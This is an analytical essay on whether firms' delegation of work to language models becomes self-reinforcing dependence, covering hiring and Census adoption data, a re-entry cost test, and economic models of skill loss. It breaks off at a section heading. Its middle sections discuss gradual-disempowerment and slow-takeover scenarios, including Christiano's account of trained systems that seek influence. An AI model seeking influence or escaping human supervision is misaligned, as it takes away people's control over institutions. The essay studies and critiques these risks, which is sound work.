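# Is early delegation of work to language models becoming self-reinforcing dependence? The evidence from 2023 to 2026

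## What counts as self-reinforcing dependence

Large language models are programs that produce text and computer code on request. Since 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, firms have given these models work that employees used to do: drafting documents, writing code, answering customers and, in some places, making decisions. The question is whether a firm that hands over work can later take it back, or whether handing it over reduces the firm's ability to do so and leads it to hand over more.

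Early delegation could become self-reinforcing dependence in at least four ways. First, a firm may hire fewer beginners. At Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Second, a firm may cut training. For example, an accounting firm might close its trainee scheme because a model now does the reconciliations on which trainees used to learn. Third, a firm may lose its experts, for example if the last two engineers who understand a billing system retire and nobody replaces them. Fourth, a firm may rebuild its workflows around the model. Anthropic's engineers described becoming managers of software agents, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*.

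The accounting firm and the billing system are invented. The Anthropic cases are real, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The company tripled in size in a year and its technical hiring grew, so a falling junior share need not mean fewer junior hires. A firm that makes 100 technical hires one year, 27% of them junior, and 300 the next, 9% of them junior, hires 27 juniors both years. AI does seem to be part of the reason for the shift, since around a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers reported hiring less because of it, according to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. So far, the evidence of lost expertise is mostly people's worries. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried about current staff "losing deeper technical competence".

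### Use, dependence and the ratchet

*Delegation* means giving a language model a task or decision that a person used to handle. It ranges from a translator asking a chatbot about one awkward idiom to an agency sending the whole text to a model and employing no translators.

*Dependence* on a tool means that the user could not readily bear the consequences of giving it up. *Self-reinforcing dependence*, or a ratchet, is dependence in which each round of delegation makes the next more likely and a return to human work harder. The *re-entry cost* is the money, time and skill needed to put people back on the delegated work. It includes recruitment, training, rewriting procedures and the mistakes people make while they relearn the job.

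Dependence on language models is self-reinforcing only if the more people use them, the harder it becomes to stop. People often confuse this with heavy use, or with difficulty stopping that doesn't grow with use.

Heavy use is the easiest of these to observe and the least informative. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its US small-business programme. Of their firms, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Many of the others could presumably stop using it at short notice and lose only some convenience.

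There is also limited evidence that withdrawal would be costly. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which asked small firms that use AI what would happen if their access were limited. 78% said their growth would slow, and 75% expected damage to their profits. The Chamber has an obvious interest in that answer. Even if the answer is right, most firms would say much the same about their telephones, and a cost measured at a single date can't show whether dependence is growing.

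To show that dependence is self-reinforcing, researchers would have to measure how hard it is to stop delegating, either at the same firm on two dates or at similar firms that began delegating at different times, and find that stopping is harder after longer delegation. Repeating the Chamber's question every year would not be enough. Better tools alone could raise the percentages, even if staff could still do the work by hand as well as before.

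A much larger worry also depends on this property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems and end in existential catastrophe, without a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the drift they posit as "effectively irreversible". A rising cost of return would be some reason to expect irreversibility, while widespread use alone is not. However, a loss of human influence has to be judged by its own criteria, and firms' accounts could not show whether those are met.

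### The re-entry test

A break-even rule makes the idea concrete. A firm goes back to human work when

**G × T > C(t)**

G is the yearly gain from going back, T is the number of years the firm plans for, and C(t) is the re-entry cost at time t after delegation. Delegation is a ratchet if C(t) rises with t.

A hypothetical firm has handed its customer correspondence to a model and is unhappy with the result. Switching back to people would make it $0.3 million a year better off after wages, because it would lose fewer customers. The firm plans three years ahead, so switching back is worth $0.9 million, ignoring discounting. Six months after delegation, most of the old team is still at the firm and the old procedures still work, so switching back costs $0.4 million and the firm does it. After three years, the staff and procedures are gone, switching back costs $1.2 million, and the firm stays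 with a system it would rather not have. If the cost rises linearly between those dates, it passes $0.9 million a little over two years after delegation.

The gain from going back was the same on both dates. Only C(t) moved.

The firm could still go back. If it planned five years ahead instead of three, going back would be worth $1.5 million, enough to justify even the higher cost. A steep price rise by the model's supplier could have the same effect by raising G. A ratchet in this sense makes return harder and rarer, but whether return becomes impossible depends on how far C(t) rises and how far ahead the firm plans.

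G can also be negative, and I suspect that many loose claims of dependence describe this case. If the model does the work better or more cheaply than people did, the firm has no reason to go back, even if re-entry cost nothing. Losing the model would hurt the firm, and the firm would say so in a survey, but it keeps using the model because it prefers to. The test is informative only where a firm would like to return.

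A cost of leaving that is high from the first day can keep a firm in place just as effectively as one that rises over time, but a careful buyer can see it before signing. When the cost rises, the firm signs up while both entering and leaving are cheap, and by the time it has learned enough to want to leave, leaving has become expensive.

A rise in C(t) counts only if the delegation itself caused it, because staff left, skills faded, or the firm rewrote its procedures around the model. A rise caused by higher wages across the economy doesn't count, since those make it more expensive to put people back on any job. C(t) can also fall. A firm that wants its old function back will find recruitment easier if its competitors have just laid off experienced people.

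Other firms can also push the cost up. A company that stops hiring beginners can recruit experienced staff from companies that still train beginners, but if most companies stop at once, there will be fewer experienced people to recruit. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* reported that Anthropic now hires more people with long experience because, according to co-founder Jack Clark, the "returns on intuition" have grown. If many employers came to the same view, experienced staff would become more expensive and fewer people would gain the experience to join them. Some employers may cut their investment in skills before a model can do the work because they expect that one soon will (anticipatory disinvestment).

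The formula covers only half of the definition. A ratchet also requires that one round of delegation make the next more likely, and a rising C(t) does not guarantee that. A firm could be unable to take back its correspondence and still have people do its accounts for decades. Delegation might lead to more delegation by creating a shortage of people, but this needs separate evidence. With fewer juniors coming up, the next piece of work would go to the model because nobody else is free to do it.

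### How far delegation has gone

The Census Bureau has asked firms about their use of AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which provides the longest official US series on the subject. It sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawn from a sample of 1.2 million. About 20,000 answered each round in late 2025, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

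The wording of the question has changed twice. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", then widened this to "any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that the Bureau's interviews had found respondents who answered no although they used AI in hiring, accounting or project management. In October 2026, after an executive order by President Trump, the question began to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was the new name for AI. The table combines figures from Allen; Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026); and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table by the consultancy Kent Applied.

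| Period | Wording | Firms answering yes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | AI, goods or services | 3–5%, depending on firm size | Willison |
| September 2025 | AI, goods or services | about 9.6% (implied by a rise of 3.9 points, or 68%, in a year) | Allen |
| Two weeks to November 16, 2025 | AI, any business function | 17.3% | Kent Applied |
| Two weeks to October 4, 2026 | AI, any business function | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
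| Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence", any business function | 25.0% | Kent Applied |

The change in the question's wording accounts for nearly all of the jump in autumn 2025. At the earlier pace of 3.9 points a year, two months of real growth would explain less than one point of it. Figures collected under the second wording can be fairly compared with each other, and they show that use grew by 7.3 points in under eleven months. That is slightly faster than firms had expected. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of them expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The newest figures need more care because the share of firms answering "do not know" jumped from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first round after the renaming, as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do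 Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported, and nobody has established why.

Depending on what is counted, accurate figures can make delegation look widespread or marginal. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so the Census figure for around the end of 2025 rises from 18% of firms to 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weights firms by employment. Allen compares this with two other surveys from November 2025, which found that 41% of the workforce had used generative AI for work and 78% worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI. Only 12% had used generative AI at work daily in the previous week.

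None of these numbers measures delegated work, though. A firm can answer yes to the Census question because one employee used one tool once in two weeks, and the Bureau's examples of AI include older machine learning as well as language models. The same working paper finds that 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions. The series also shows only the net change in adoption, which combines firms that start using AI with firms that stop. The Bureau surveys each business four or five times a year, so its raw records might show how many stop using AI, but not how difficult or damaging it was to stop.

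Employment figures provide some indirect evidence about C(t). Executives at over 90% of some 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported that AI had no effect on their employment between 2023 and 2025, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese summary of the survey. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who use AI reported no change in their workforce. Re-entry should be fairly easy where the staff are still in place, which would put most firms closer to the six-month end of the invented example than to the three-year end. This inference is rough because people can stay in their jobs while their skills fade.

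### What each kind of evidence can show

Predictions describe what a ratchet would look like, and formal models show which assumptions would produce one, but neither can establish that one exists. Labour statistics cover whole countries but reveal little about motive, and layoff counts miss the jobs that firms never advertise. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* found that the small businesses it surveyed were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay somebody off. Employers' own records can reveal motive, but only for one firm at a time, and that firm may be unrepresentative. While Anthropic's junior share was falling, its economist Peter McCrory saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market as a whole, Fortune (2026) reported. Experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by testing how people perform once the tool is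 taken away, but they rarely follow anyone for years. Contracts show the price of leaving a supplier, which is one part of the re-entry cost. A case report of a firm that went back shows that going back was possible there, but not how many other firms wanted to and could not. Surveys record beliefs about costs that most respondents have never faced. Historical precedents such as the autopilot cover decades, long enough for skills to fade and for people to notice, but evidence from flying may not apply well to writing.

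All the direct evidence is limited by the short period it covers. Somebody who started a first job in early 2023 has less than four years' experience at the end of 2026, out of a working life of perhaps forty. If it takes about ten years to train a senior engineer (a round number, for illustration), any shortage of senior engineers caused by a firm not hiring beginners in 2025 will appear in 2035. Three years of data can therefore show a fall in junior hiring, but not yet the shortage of experts that is supposed to follow. Workflows and supplier contracts change faster, so a rise in C(t) could already be visible there if anyone has measured it.

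## What the gradual disempowerment scenarios predict

A firm that cannot take back its correspondence from AI has a local problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes what might follow if most firms and public institutions came to rely on AI in the same way. Its six authors posted it in January 2025. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented a shorter version, *Position*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July.

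The gradual disempowerment argument starts from the fact that economies and governments serve people fairly well, although nothing guarantees this. People keep these institutions responsive partly through explicit means, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly implicitly, because the institutions need their labour and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated even if nobody demands it.

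*Gradual Disempowerment* uses coffee as an example. People in rich countries can rely on getting a cup because they have wages to spend and because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money. Nobody in the supply chain has to care about the people drinking it. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

If AI did most of the work, both kinds of control would weaken. Strikers would lose their leverage once an employer could manage without them, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens. States funded by oil revenue already partly show this effect, since they depend less on their citizens and can act more independently. Kulveit and colleagues think people could easily overlook the loss of implicit control because nobody has ever lived without it. By the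 end of the process, people would no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and might struggle to survive.

Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to disobey anyone. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that AIs in China and America were unlikely to collude with each other, and that checks and balances would probably hold. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, replied that the scenario involves no collusion, because each firm or government hands over control to avoid losing to one that does. He adds an assumption that is unstated in the original paper, that owners will let their AI systems act without direct human control because closely supervised systems will lose. If supervision turns out to take little time or money, that part of the argument is much weaker.

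### Four pressures on firms

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that would drive the change in the economy. One is competition, because a firm whose managers check every decision may be slower than a rival that lets a model decide, and may lose customers to it. Another, which they call scalability asymmetries, is that human experts take years to train and can't be copied, while another copy of a model needs only computing power. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer firms built around models.

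The third pressure comes from governance gaps. Employers must follow minimum-wage and safety rules for their staff and pay social security contributions, but they face few equivalent costs when they use a model. "Gradual Disempowerment" uses the phrase "regulatory vacuum", which was too strong even in January 2025 because the European Union had already passed its AI law, although that law did not address payroll costs.

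The fourth is anticipatory disinvestment, which matters most for the question of a ratchet. Firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill if they expect AI to replace it. They invest in AI instead, fewer people acquire the skill, and firms then need AI more. Economists have modelled this loop formally, but a simple example shows how it starts. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $70,000 and earns it $20,000 a year for five years, or $100,000 in total. If a model takes over the work after two years, the training earns only $40,000. If the firm thinks these two outcomes are equally likely, its expected return is $70,000 and it just breaks even. If it thinks the takeover is more likely than that, it cancels the training, and the junior stays untrained even if the takeover never happens.

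Anticipatory disinvestment raises the re-entry cost, C(t), while competition lowers G, the gain from returning to human work. A firm that would gain nothing by returning is not caught in a ratchet, but society as a whole could want human work back even when no single firm would profit from restoring it. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen even if re-entry costs never rose. Firms could also be caught in a ratchet without any wider loss of human influence.

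### Six predictions

Kulveit and colleagues propose what to measure but do not say which results would prove them wrong. The six predictions below are an interpretation of their argument, and they did not propose the tests.

1. *Firms that keep humans in the work lose ground.* By 2026, firms that took people off a task should be winning customers or investment from competitors that kept them. A fair comparison has to begin before the delegation, because well-run firms may both adopt AI early and grow quickly anyway. If firms that kept or restored human staff hold their market share, that counts against the prediction. Early results may also concern a milder contest, because *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. A law firm that beats its rivals by giving its lawyers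 AI assistants has not shown that it could do without the lawyers.

2. *Investment in skills falls before automation is complete.* Employers should be cutting trainee places, and students avoiding the affected subjects, while people still do most of the work. Ideally, employers' own documents would give expected automation as the reason. Steady training budgets in the occupations most exposed to AI would count against the prediction, and so would equally deep cuts in jobs that AI cannot touch, since those would suggest a general downturn.

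3. *Authority follows tasks.* A model that drafted refund decisions in 2024 should be issuing refunds by 2026, with higher limits and fewer checks. The prediction fails if tasks move to models while people keep a real power to refuse. Formal approval is poor evidence of such power, because a clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day may not be reading them. A falling rejection rate is ambiguous too, since the model may simply have improved, and *Who's in Charge?* warns against treating deference to AI as disempowerment in itself. An employer could learn more by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the clerk catches.

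4. *Prosperity masks the shift.* Output and profits should look healthy while people's share of income, or of business decisions, falls. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as opposed to the absolute kind in which people cannot afford necessities. Growth with a stable human share would count against it. Widespread public alarm would count against the masking, even if the shift were real.

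5. *Economic gains are used to weaken political and cultural resistance.* Companies that profit from AI should be spending some of the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and restrictions should fail or loosen as a result. Lobbying alone shows very little because every rich industry does it. The authors' own historical example is tobacco. Laws that restrict AI and survive the industry's opposition would be evidence against this prediction.

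6. *Reversal becomes practically impossible.* Nobody could confirm this by 2026. An early sign would be rising re-entry costs, with some firms trying to go back and failing. Cheap returns after several years of delegation would count against it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a high bar for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it, and dependence need not lead there.

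Kulveit and colleagues write that it is "currently possible to intervene", so even a long list of firms that successfully went back to human work would not refute them. Such a list would refute only the stronger claim that it is already too late to intervene.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, describes one possible order of events in its profile of the problem, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment*. The first adopters succeed, and their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Signs that the systems are failing people appear only after that. If events follow this order, the first prediction should come true well before the sixth, and early adopters should be pleased with the results. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of this is.

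### Missing dates and rising wages

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives no timetable. It quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who places most of the danger of people ceding control between 2030 and 2040, but it does not adopt his estimate. If he is right, data from 2023 to 2026 can show at most the beginning of that process.

One of the paper's graphs makes testing even harder. It plots a simplified model in which AI takes over tasks until people have none left, and wages rise at first but collapse before AI takes the last task. The usual explanation is that cheap machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, until too many people compete for too few of them.

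Good wage figures in 2026 are therefore equally consistent with the scenario being true or false. Suppose somebody gives the scenario a 20% chance of being true and thinks wages are 90% likely to look good in 2026 either way. Good figures should then leave the estimate at 20%, because evidence should change it only if that evidence is more likely under one view than the other. If the same person thinks early cuts to training are 80% likely under the scenario and 40% likely otherwise, seeing such cuts should raise the estimate to 33%. The percentages are invented for illustration.

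Researchers would therefore learn more from measuring training, who has real authority over decisions, and how hard it would be to stop delegating than from measuring growth or wages. Even so, a country can run short of accountants without its citizens losing any control over their government.

The scenarios are also hard to test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may shrink too subtly for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority, and calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment. The warning may well be right, but it also lets a defender of the scenarios explain away any year in which no loss of control is visible. Mowshowitz thinks humanity may already have passed the point of no return, now that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released its model r1 for anyone to download, and no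 firm's return to human staff could refute that claim.

### Two related scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (paulfchristiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow catastrophe almost six years before Kulveit and colleagues did. In the first half of the post, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they cannot. For example, a call centre might close more tickets each month while solving fewer of its customers' problems. In the second half, training produces systems that seek influence, which leads to a sudden breakdown.

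Christiano described what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving that problem would not be enough. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a halfway stage would be unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who could no longer repair it would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano thought the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker. If either of them is right, the decline may show up in the data only shortly before it is complete, or may never happen.

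In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an "accumulative" path to catastrophe, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption, weaken society's ability to recover until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her account implies a growing record of damage before the collapse, while Kulveit and colleagues allow for efficient public services and less crime until late in the process of disempowerment. In Kasirzadeh's account, a firm that no longer has staff able to do its work without a model would matter mainly because it would be vulnerable if the model failed.

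### Would people resist?

In both accounts, society moves towards disaster with little resistance. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds this implausible. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, he credits the scenarios with taking the economy, culture and politics seriously. But he thinks they are still technologically deterministic, because they assume that technology develops under its own momentum and society merely reacts. He argues that all their feedback loops increase the risk and none slows it down.

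One thing Jedlička finds missing is how people interpret events. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for them. Such beliefs can lead to organised action. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and US screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects more such action because many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He concedes that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

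Institutions also differ, and early choices constrain later ones. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a dispute over railway track widths by political decision. Such lock-in often comes from sunk costs and routines rather than better technology. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge rather than end in one global loss of control. Lock-in only partly supports his case, because it shows that politics can redirect a technology but also gives a reason to expect that firms will find it hard to reverse early choices.

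The psychological mechanisms he describes also have opposing effects. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will feel that AI threatens their freedom and fight it, a response called reactance. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" opposing each other in politics. The expectation of very advanced AI could then cause a social upheaval before the technology exists, which could redirect or stop its development. He calls this the social singularity.

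Two of these criticisms go too far. Kulveit and colleagues do consider forces that might slow the process, and devote a section to why those forces might fail. For example, a state could tax AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs. But those people would then depend on the state, which would no longer depend on their taxes, and this would weaken them politically. The scenarios also include a self-fulfilling belief, in anticipatory disinvestment, though Jedlička says they leave such beliefs out. The real disagreement is about whether resistance would be strong enough to prevent disempowerment.

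The best reply to him combines arguments that others made before his paper appeared. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so each job handed to AI weakens the next strike. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) extends this to government, arguing that delegation erodes the human capacity people need to contest decisions. Differences between countries may not help for long either, since Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back could end up weaker than those that do not. Mowshowitz argues that stopping people from using AI would be even harder than getting the world to agree to pause its development, because it would mean restraining every firm and government that gains from AI.

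This reply is strong against late resistance but much weaker against early resistance, such as the screenwriters' strike, which took place while the studios still needed them. If workers and voters win lasting limits before they lose their leverage, Jedlička is right that the smooth version of the scenario fails. Protections that survive the next round of contract negotiations would be better evidence for him than the number of protests. The absence of major unrest by 2026 would not refute him, because he allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

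His critique is weakest against the second prediction. Graduates who were never hired have no employer to strike against, unlike people trying to protect existing jobs. A firm can drop its trainee scheme without dismissing anybody, so a large fall in training could meet little organised opposition.

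## Economic models of skill loss and broken training

Three years of data are too few to show whether less training leads to a shortage of experts, so economists have built mathematical models to work out what their assumptions imply. Dependence would be self-reinforcing if delegation caused a loss of skill and that loss caused more delegation. Several of the models include only the effect of delegation on skill.

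### Who teaches the beginners

Much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people learn it through practice and by working alongside other experts. A junior banker can learn from a manual how to fill in a financial model, but learns which numbers to distrust by working with someone who has been misled by such numbers before.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy based on this kind of learning. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Machines can do only some of the routine tasks, so every expert who produces anything needs several novices.

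Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each working expert needs four novices. The best 25 experts hire all the novices, and the other 75 produce nothing. Then a machine starts doing half of the novices' tasks, so each expert needs only two novices and 50 experts can work. Output rises at once, because the machine is better at routine tasks and twice as many experts are producing. No novice loses a job, but half of them now learn from experts ranked 26th to 50th instead of the top 25. They become weaker experts and, later, weaker teachers. Best practice spreads more slowly, so growth can fall. Ide's introduction does not quantify the slowdown.

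Novices would pay to train with a top expert, but they have no savings, and banks will not lend against knowledge they cannot repossess. Since wages cannot fall below zero, novices can offer experts only their labour, which AI has made less valuable.

The result can also reverse if automation cuts the time experts spend on supervision. A top expert might then run two projects with two novices on each and teach four people, as before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better, but he concedes that there is little direct evidence on which juniors work with which mentors. His model also lacks the feedback that would make dependence self-reinforcing. Machines do every task they can from the start, so weaker experts do not lead to more automation.

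According to Ide's summary, Garicano and Rayo ask whether an apprenticeship between one expert and one novice remains viable with AI. In a hypothetical law firm, a trainee's routine work is worth $50,000 a year to a partner, who pays her $30,000 and spends $15,000 worth of time teaching her. The partner gains $5,000. If a model can do some of the routine work, and the value of the trainee's routine work falls to $40,000, the partner loses $5,000 a year. The apprenticeship can still be viable if the trainee accepts $25,000 or less, or if AI raises the value of the rest of her work by at least $5,000.

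### Why a manager lets skill fade

In Ide's model, people lose skill because they had worse teachers. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who already has the skill and stops practising it. A decision-maker chooses how intensively the worker uses AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the worker produces

**output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u**

Here u is AI use and S is skill, measured as what the worker would produce without AI. The skill-neutral effect, α, is the same for every user, while the knowledge-complementary effect, βS, grows with the user's skill. The term γ represents the diminishing returns to delegation, which arise because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Reports that follow a template have a high α and a low β, since a senior partner gets little more out of the tool than a first-year associate does. Strategy advice for a client has a low α and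 a high β.

Skill changes according to

**dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]**

where S̄ is the worker's full potential and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Somebody who uses AI half the time drifts towards half of their potential.

Caosun and Aral's main result is that a manager who foresees all of this may still choose to accept the loss. With their illustrative values (κ = 0.3, γ = 1, S̄ = 1 and a discount rate of 10% a year) and both α and β set to 1, the best choice is to use AI at an intensity of 0.125. Output rises by 11% on the first day. Skill then falls gradually from 1 to 0.875, and output drops below its original level after about seven years, eventually settling 1.6% below it. Adoption is still worthwhile because, at that discount rate, the early gains outweigh the later losses.

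If the worker stops using AI, output drops by 11% at once, and half of the lost skill returns in 2.3 years. An owner who discounts the future at 2% would make this change, but one who discounts it at 10% would not, so the choice depends on the planning horizon, as it did in the re-entry test. In this model, the cost of going back, C(t), rises with delegation but levels off, and practice restores all of the lost skill.

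In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who chooses how much to use AI never ends up worse off overall than without it, because they could choose not to use it. The trap in the paper's title arises when someone else sets the level of use. In one example, a manager with a three-year horizon sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The manager's choice leaves the worker with 14% less skill, and the worker carries that loss into the next job.

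In the model, dependence becomes fully self-reinforcing when β is well below 1, meaning that the tool mostly replaces judgement. Weaker workers then gain most from AI and use it most, which weakens them further, while stronger workers use it very little and keep improving. In one calibration, where full potential is a skill level of 5, workers who start below about 1.67 eventually lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach full potential. A more impatient manager raises this threshold, which can leave a middling worker below it. This result is the clearest argument in the literature for letting trainees learn a job before they get the tool.

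All of this assumes that using AI never teaches the user anything, which Caosun and Aral list as a limitation. A programmer who delegates routine code may get better at designing systems, but the equations would include only the loss of skill from delegating.

A firm may also have its own reasons to preserve skill. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), the worker is slower than the AI, so keeping the worker involved lowers output today but benefits the firm later if the AI fails or if portable skill helps the firm in the labour market. If, for example, involvement costs $5,000 in lost output and would save $40,000 in a failure, it is worth paying for when the chance of failure exceeds 12.5%. A firm that expects much more reliable AI next year will therefore stop paying this year. This anticipatory disinvestment leaves the firm without a fallback if the AI turns out to be less reliable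 than expected.

### Knowledge that no firm owns

Some skills benefit people outside the firm that pays for them. A nurse who works out why a pump keeps failing may tell colleagues elsewhere, who benefit without paying. If she asks an AI system instead, she solves her problem but nobody else learns from it. *AI, human cognition and knowledge collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a society that depends on such spillovers. In the model, as *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) summarises it, AI agents replace the effort that produces general knowledge, and the economy can tip into a state where that knowledge vanishes even though everyone still gets excellent personal advice. Each person's choice is sensible, and no single employer can prevent the outcome by training its own staff.

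Skilled people may also leave a trade because buyers stop checking who is skilled. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, gives the condition for checking as

**g × Δq ≥ c**

where g is how reliably a check can distinguish work based on long learning from a cheap imitation, Δq is the difference in value between them, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a carefully researched report is worth $100 and a superficial one $60, and a check costs $15. If checks are 50% reliable they are worth $20 and buyers make them. If better models cut reliability to 25%, checks are worth $10 and buyers stop. With equal numbers of each kind on the market, buyers will then pay the average, $80. A researcher whose good report costs $85 to produce gives up, the average falls, and the next researcher gives up too.

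Cao's loop can therefore occur without anyone losing skills, but it does require that buyers cannot easily discover quality afterwards. Lawyers, by contrast, have a strong reason to keep checking, because courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that AI had invented. Even in law, Cao argues, having fewer juniors today would leave fewer people able to check later, which would raise c.

### Hysteresis

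Hysteresis means that an effect persists after its cause is removed. An office might delegate most of its work to a model once the model is 85% as good as its staff, and keep delegating even if the model drops to 80%, because the staff have since forgotten how to do the work. This kind of dependence would be much harder to escape than the kind in Caosun and Aral's basic model.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, get hysteresis from two equations. The letters have new meanings here:

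**dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD**

**dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δ(1 − D)D²**

H is human capability and D is the share of work delegated, both between 0 and 1, and K is the capability of the AI. People learn at speed α from the work they still do, and forget at speed β. Learning also requires some existing skill, except for a small term, ε = 0.01, that lets people start again from nothing. Delegation grows when the AI is more capable than people (γ) and when others are delegating too (δ).

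These equations do make delegation self-reinforcing. As H falls, the gap between K and H widens, so people delegate more and practise less, which lowers H further. For any K below 1 there are two stable outcomes, full capability with no delegation and no capability with full delegation, and a population's history determines which one it reaches. In simulations that add random variation, average capability stays above 0.80 as long as K is below 0.80. As the tool improves further, average capability drops to about 0.59 when K is 0.85 and 0.16 when K is 0.90.

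Recovery is slower than loss because people with little skill learn slowly. At the rates Park and colleagues fit to school mathematics scores, a population takes about twice as long to go from no capability back to half as it does to lose half under full delegation.

The word "irreversible" in the paper's subtitle is too strong. Park and colleagues estimate that recovering from full dependence takes around 1/(αε), which is 100/α. But solving their equation with delegation set to zero shows that skill recovers from zero to half in 4.6/α, more than 20 times faster. That is under five years if α is 1 a year, and 46 years if α is 0.1. So whether dependence lasts in practice depends on α, and the estimate from school scores uses the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation.

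The result also depends heavily on the social-pressure term. When K is zero, the AI is useless, yet a fully dependent population stays dependent because everyone keeps copying everyone else. Real firms would presumably notice that the AI was useless, even though they do sometimes follow fashion.

The threshold is hard to apply to real jobs. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on exams and coding tests by expert scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, already past the threshold. But a model that does nearly as well as a lawyer on a bar exam can't necessarily do 86% of a lawyer's work.

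They nonetheless offer the results as "quantitative foundations" for governing AI. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. Their model also has a tipping point at which the stable state disappears, but it allows AI to improve human thinking as well as weaken it. They call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question", which is the right description of hysteresis in all of these models.

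The same mathematics suggests that continued practice is a fairly undemanding remedy. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), a population that has tipped into heavy AI use may stay there even after the original cause has gone. If people keep enough practice while they work with AI, the model no longer has a second stable state, and this hysteresis disappears. Park and colleagues similarly find that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability.

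### A forecast in which the junior share rises

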